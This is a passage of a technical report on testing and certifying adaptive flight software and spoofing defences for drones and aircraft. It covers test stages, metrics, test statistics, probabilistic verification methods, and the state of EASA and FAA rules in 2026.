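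An attacker may find it easier to trigger the backup than to take control of the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo aircraft that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area, so that it can't fly over a town. This protects people from a faulty autopilot. But if the boundary check relied on GNSS alone, a spoofer could bring the aircraft down by making it appear to be outside the area. Spoofing could also make an aircraft heading for the town appear to be inside the area.

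ASTM requires a priority order when several backups are available, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. For an aircraft that may be under attack, the order should also put actions the software can easily reverse, such as slowing down, ahead of landing or opening a parachute.

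## Testing and certifying an aircraft that adapts

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of an adapting aircraft separately. One team runs a spoofing detector on recorded data and another runs a recovery controller in simulation, but neither test shows whether the two would work together in flight. A regulator has to judge the whole aircraft, including how it behaves after a false alarm.

### From simulation to live interference

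A test campaign can begin with cheap tests that cover thousands of attacks and end with a few expensive flights close to real conditions.

| Stage | What is real | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The flight software | Searching for the worst attacks and faults |
| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer and GNSS receiver as well | Measuring delays and computing time |
| Flight with altered readings | The whole aircraft and the weather | Measuring how the aircraft handles a switch |
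| Live interference | The false radio signals too | Checking that the earlier tests imitated the attack well |

In a simulation, false readings can change the vehicle's path, which they can't do in the recorded car drives used to test the TAS-S detector. A simulation can also combine problems that would be too dangerous to combine in flight, such as a weak rotor, a gust and a spoofed position during a landing.

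*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the aircraft's own computer and receiver to a simulated flight. A signal generator feeds the receiver false signals through a cable, so none escape, and adjusts them as the simulated aircraft moves.

This stage can show whether the flight computer is fast enough. ASSURE tested software that recalculates a drone's control settings mid-flight to reduce the danger to people below. In simulated flights with a weak rotor, a sensor error or wind, it cut the calculated risk of hitting a person by 44–53%, compared with 8–24% for settings prepared before the flight. But on a computer with eight processor cores, the calculation took 8 to 54 seconds on average, depending on the problem, and almost 400 seconds in the worst case. A drone flying at 10 metres a second travels 540 metres in 54 seconds, and a small flight computer would probably take longer to do the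 calculation.

In the first test flights, the team can alter the sensor readings in software, as most of the drone experiments described earlier did. Live interference comes last because it needs the most preparation. Most countries prohibit unauthorized transmissions on satellite-navigation frequencies, so the team needs approval from radio and aviation authorities. It also needs a remote site and a way to measure the aircraft's true position without GNSS, for example by tracking it from the ground. Norwegian government agencies run a live-interference test event called Jammertest on the island of Andøya.

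Published tests are usually limited. ASSURE's *Mitigating GPS and ADS-B Risks for UAS* (2023), a study for the FAA, took much of its evidence from simulated flight data. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) found no standard benchmarks for how well small drones resist jamming. Studies use different jammers, assumptions and metrics, so it is hard to tell which of two published defences is better.

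### What to measure

Testers should record the detection delay, which is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm, and how far the attack moved the aircraft in that time. The largest displacement matters more than the average. If a spoofer moves a drone 12 metres before the alarm in nine flights and 180 metres in the tenth, the average is only about 29 metres, but the drone could have hit a building on the tenth flight.

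Measuring false alarms per flight hour takes long flights without attacks, in the places and weather most likely to trigger false alarms. Flights over an open test field in good weather will underestimate the rate for a drone working between tall buildings.

A mission should count as completed only if the aircraft also kept a safe distance from people and obstacles. Testers should count emergency landings separately from crashes, because a defence that lands the aircraft safely after every attack suits very different uses from one that lets it finish most missions but crash in the rest.

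Researchers often don't measure the harm done by needless adaptation. Testers can do this by flying the same attack-free mission twice, triggering the alarm by hand on one of the flights, and comparing the route, the clearance from obstacles and the energy used. The 500 simulated missions with SpecGuard were a rare test of this kind. Testers should trigger some of the alarms at bad moments, such as just before touchdown or when the battery is low.

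In ASSURE's results, after a rotor weakened, the settings prepared in advance to protect people left the drone about four times as far from its target, on average, as the ordinary settings did. If a false alarm triggered such settings on a healthy drone, the drone might miss its destination for no benefit.

Testers should make each of these measurements twice. The first test should use a fixed set of attacks, so that a buyer or regulator can compare aircraft. In the second, a separate team that has the software and knows the defence should search for the attack that does the most damage. The team should report how long it searched, because failing to find a weakness in one day is weak evidence that none exists. The developers need to freeze the software before this search, since a threshold that they retune after every attack will look better than it is.

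### What failure-free tests can prove

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an aircraft fails 1% of trials, the chance that it passes 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is about 3/*n*. If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the team needs roughly 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

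The same rule applies to hours of flight. Showing a false-alarm rate below one in 100 hours takes 300 hours without a false alarm, which a small company could manage. The usual target for catastrophic failures on large passenger aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 1,600 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying five hours a day.

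These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble later flights. Three hundred flights over the same field in the same week provide little evidence about fog or snow. An aircraft that keeps what it learns also changes between trials, so the 300 trials test 300 slightly different systems. Testers can avoid this by resetting the software to the same state before each trial and treating any adaptation during the mission as part of the trial.

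An attacker doesn't choose attacks at random, which limits these statistics much more. Suppose a detector misses only spoofers that shift the position at 0.5 to 0.6 metres a second, and the testers choose speeds at random between 0 and 20 metres a second. On average, one trial in 200 will use a speed that the detector misses, so there is a 22% chance that 300 trials will all pass. Even if the testers measured the failure rate perfectly, they would report 0.5%, but an attacker who discovers the weakness will evade the detector every time.

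### Combining test data with a model

A mathematical model can extend test results to situations that nobody has tested directly. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a method for vehicles that steer by camera:

1. Engineers divide the vehicle's possible states into small tiles, place the vehicle in each tile, and record the positions its vision network reports. If the network is right for 180 of 200 images in one tile, its true success rate there is between about 85% and 94%, with 95% confidence. The method keeps the whole range instead of assuming 90%.
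2. A program called a model checker combines these ranges with the controller and the vehicle's equations of motion. It chooses the least favourable values in each range and calculates the lowest chance that the vehicle will meet its safety requirement.
3. Engineers collect new data in the place where the vehicle will operate. They then calculate how likely it is that the network's error rates there still fall within the ranges.

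The result contains two probabilities, such as 95% confidence that at least 69% of runs will be safe.

Peper and colleagues tried the method on two simple simulations, neither of which involved an aircraft. In one, a vehicle crossed a square map towards a goal whose position it could only estimate. The model guaranteed a success rate of only 58%, although all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded. Those runs alone support a rate of at least 99.5%, with 99% confidence. The model is more useful for questions that the runs don't cover, because engineers can change the starting point or the safety requirement without repeating the tests. The guarantee also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate comparison, halving their width raised it from 3.6% to 99.98%.

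In the other simulation, a network estimated a car's position from noisy images as the car tried to reach the top of a hill. The model guaranteed success in 99.91% of runs from two starting points. Both starting points were close to the goal, and the car started at or near its top speed, so this was a fairly easy case.

When conditions hadn't changed, the check on new data gave 65–78% confidence that the ranges still held. In ten altered environments it gave 0%, but the alterations were large enough to cut the success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. The researchers left out smaller changes because they couldn't clearly label them as inside or outside the model, but a careful attacker would choose a small change. They also used the median confidence across all the tiles, so on an aircraft the network could be badly wrong in almost half of them, including those nearest the runway, without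 lowering the result.

The method assumes that the controller and the equations of motion are known and fixed, but an adaptive controller changes during flight, and damage to the aircraft changes the equations of motion. The method also assumes that image errors are independent of each other. If glare spoiled 10% of images independently, three images in a row would all be spoiled about once in 1,000 times. But glare from a low sun lasts for many images, so the true figure could be close to one in ten.

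### Why adaptive flight software is hard to certify

In conventional certification, engineers trace each part of the code to a written requirement and test that it behaves as required. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), Stephen Jacklin of NASA examined why adaptive controllers don't fit this process. He found no agreed certification process for them, too few tools for analysing their stability and convergence, and no accepted measures of their performance in abnormal flight.

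A requirement for an ordinary controller can specify one correct response, such as a roll rate of 30 degrees a second at full command. An adaptive controller may respond differently to the same command on two flights because the aircraft was damaged differently on each. Its requirements therefore have to set limits on the response over time. For example, after the ailerons lose half their effect, the aircraft might have to regain a roll rate of 20 degrees a second within two seconds, without the controller's gain exceeding 12.

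Test coverage is another problem. Testers of ordinary software check that their tests have run every branch of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure means little for a neural network, because every input uses all of its neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100% coverage. The measure has a similar weakness for an adaptive controller. The controller's update law may be one line long, but its gain depends on everything the sensors have measured since take-off. A thousand test flights could all run that line without reaching the gain at which the aircraft starts to oscillate.

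A proof of convergence usually shows that the error will become small eventually, but a damaged aircraft may not have that long. If it is 100 metres up and descending at 20 metres a second, it will hit the ground in five seconds, so a controller that takes eight seconds to adapt is too slow. Certification therefore needs a limit on how long adaptation takes and how large the error becomes in the meantime, under realistic delays and sensor errors.

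### The rules in late 2026

None of the main documents on machine learning or security in aviation allows a network to keep learning in flight.

| Document | Status | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Excluded |
| EASA guidance, Issue 03 | Draft, published in June 2026 | Unsettled until EASA issues the final version |
| EASA's proposed AI rules | Not yet adopted | Unsettled until EASA adopts them |
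| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Excluded from initial approvals |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | Publication planned for June 2026, but unconfirmed | Unaddressed |
| DO-326A/ED-202A on aircraft security | In use | Unaddressed |
| EASA Part-IS on organisations' security | In force | Unaddressed |

A conventional adaptive controller, which adjusts a few gains by a fixed rule, may not count as machine learning. Its developer could try to certify it as ordinary software, but would still have to close the gaps Jacklin described.

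EASA classifies AI systems by their level of autonomy. It told ICAO in 2026 that Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. An aircraft that responds to spoofing on its own would probably be Level 3, but Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

In Issue 02, EASA also expects training to end before the network goes into an aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants to be able to trace each version of a network back to its data and training, and initially accepts only *supervised learning*, in which the training examples include the correct answers. If the weights changed during a flight, the aircraft would land with an unapproved version of the network. For now, EASA also keeps machine learning out of assurance levels A and B, the two highest in aviation, which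 apply to software whose failure could have the most serious consequences.

EASA also expects that engineers and users can understand how the system produced its results, and that the aircraft records data for accident investigators. Both expectations would suit an adapting aircraft well. Its recording would need to include every change of setting and the readings that caused it, so that investigators could work out which version of the controller was in use when an accident happened.

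The draft Issue 03, which EASA opened for ten weeks of consultation, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. This could eventually help developers of learned flight policies. But guidance on reinforcement learning doesn't by itself permit learning in flight, because a policy can finish its training before take-off.

Binding rules are further off. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act relies mainly on aviation law in this sector. EASA designed its first proposal to apply the Act's requirements to aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

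The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA will approve only fixed networks at first and wants to gain experience from individual projects. In one of these, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot makes the decision, so the network needed only level D assurance, one of the lowest levels. The FAA and Collins used the project to agree on what evidence would show that such a network meets the existing rules.

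The FAA puts more weight than EASA on tests of the finished network. It asks how accurate the network is, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all permitted inputs. EASA puts more weight on how the developer collected the data and trained the network. Both kinds of evidence lose much of their value if the network changes after approval.

ARP6983/ED-324 should give applicants one process that both the FAA and EASA accept. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first version covers only levels C and D. Its process covers training, checking and installation but offers no way to certify a network that keeps learning afterwards. EUROCAE planned a separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning, targeted for June 2027. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to hold regular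 leadership reviews of certification and automation, according to Ryan's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

The security rules deal with attacks but not with adaptation. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) sets out how a manufacturer should identify and reduce the risk of deliberate electronic interference with an aircraft's systems. Its definition of an attack includes forged data but excludes radio jamming, so a manufacturer could follow it and still do little about the most common kind of interference. Part-IS requires aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect safety. It covers an organisation's practices, such as protecting its software updates, but not how an aircraft responds to a false signal. This may change, because a document that appears to set the terms for EASA's AI rulemaking lists Part-IS among the regulations concerned.

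### Bounding the function or verifying it

Engineers disagree about whether to verify an adaptive or learned function itself or to leave it unverified and limit it with a verified monitor and backup. Supporters of the monitor point out that it stays the same when the complex function changes, so engineers can verify it once. The monitor may consist of only a few comparisons. ASSURE recommends generating the monitor's code automatically from formal requirements, which would let reviewers concentrate on whether the requirements are right.

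The calculated accident rate can also look very low. If the complex function makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to correct one in a million of these errors, the rate is one accident per billion hours.

That calculation assumes the two fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a spoofed position causes 1% of the dangerous errors and also misleads the monitor. The accident rate is then at least one per 100,000 hours, 10,000 times higher than calculated.

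Some functions also have no simple check. If only a neural network on board can tell a clear roof from one with cables across it, a simple program can't confirm its choice, and a backup may not have time to take over in the last few metres of a landing. Engineers then have to verify the network itself with attacks by an informed team, formal proofs and statistical methods, though each has limits.

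Regulators haven't settled whether designers can use runtime monitors to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring the idea, but that it doesn't reduce the assurance required of a network simply because the network is one part of a larger system. A designer who relies on a monitor should therefore expect to show that the monitor is independent of the network and of the sensors the network uses.

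An aircraft that changes its own settings in flight needs a monitor, because no current method can verify a new network within seconds. Adaptation is therefore reasonable where the result can be checked against an independent measurement, such as roll rate or height above the ground. Where nothing else on board can check a network's output, it is safer to fix the network's weights before take-off and verify it directly.
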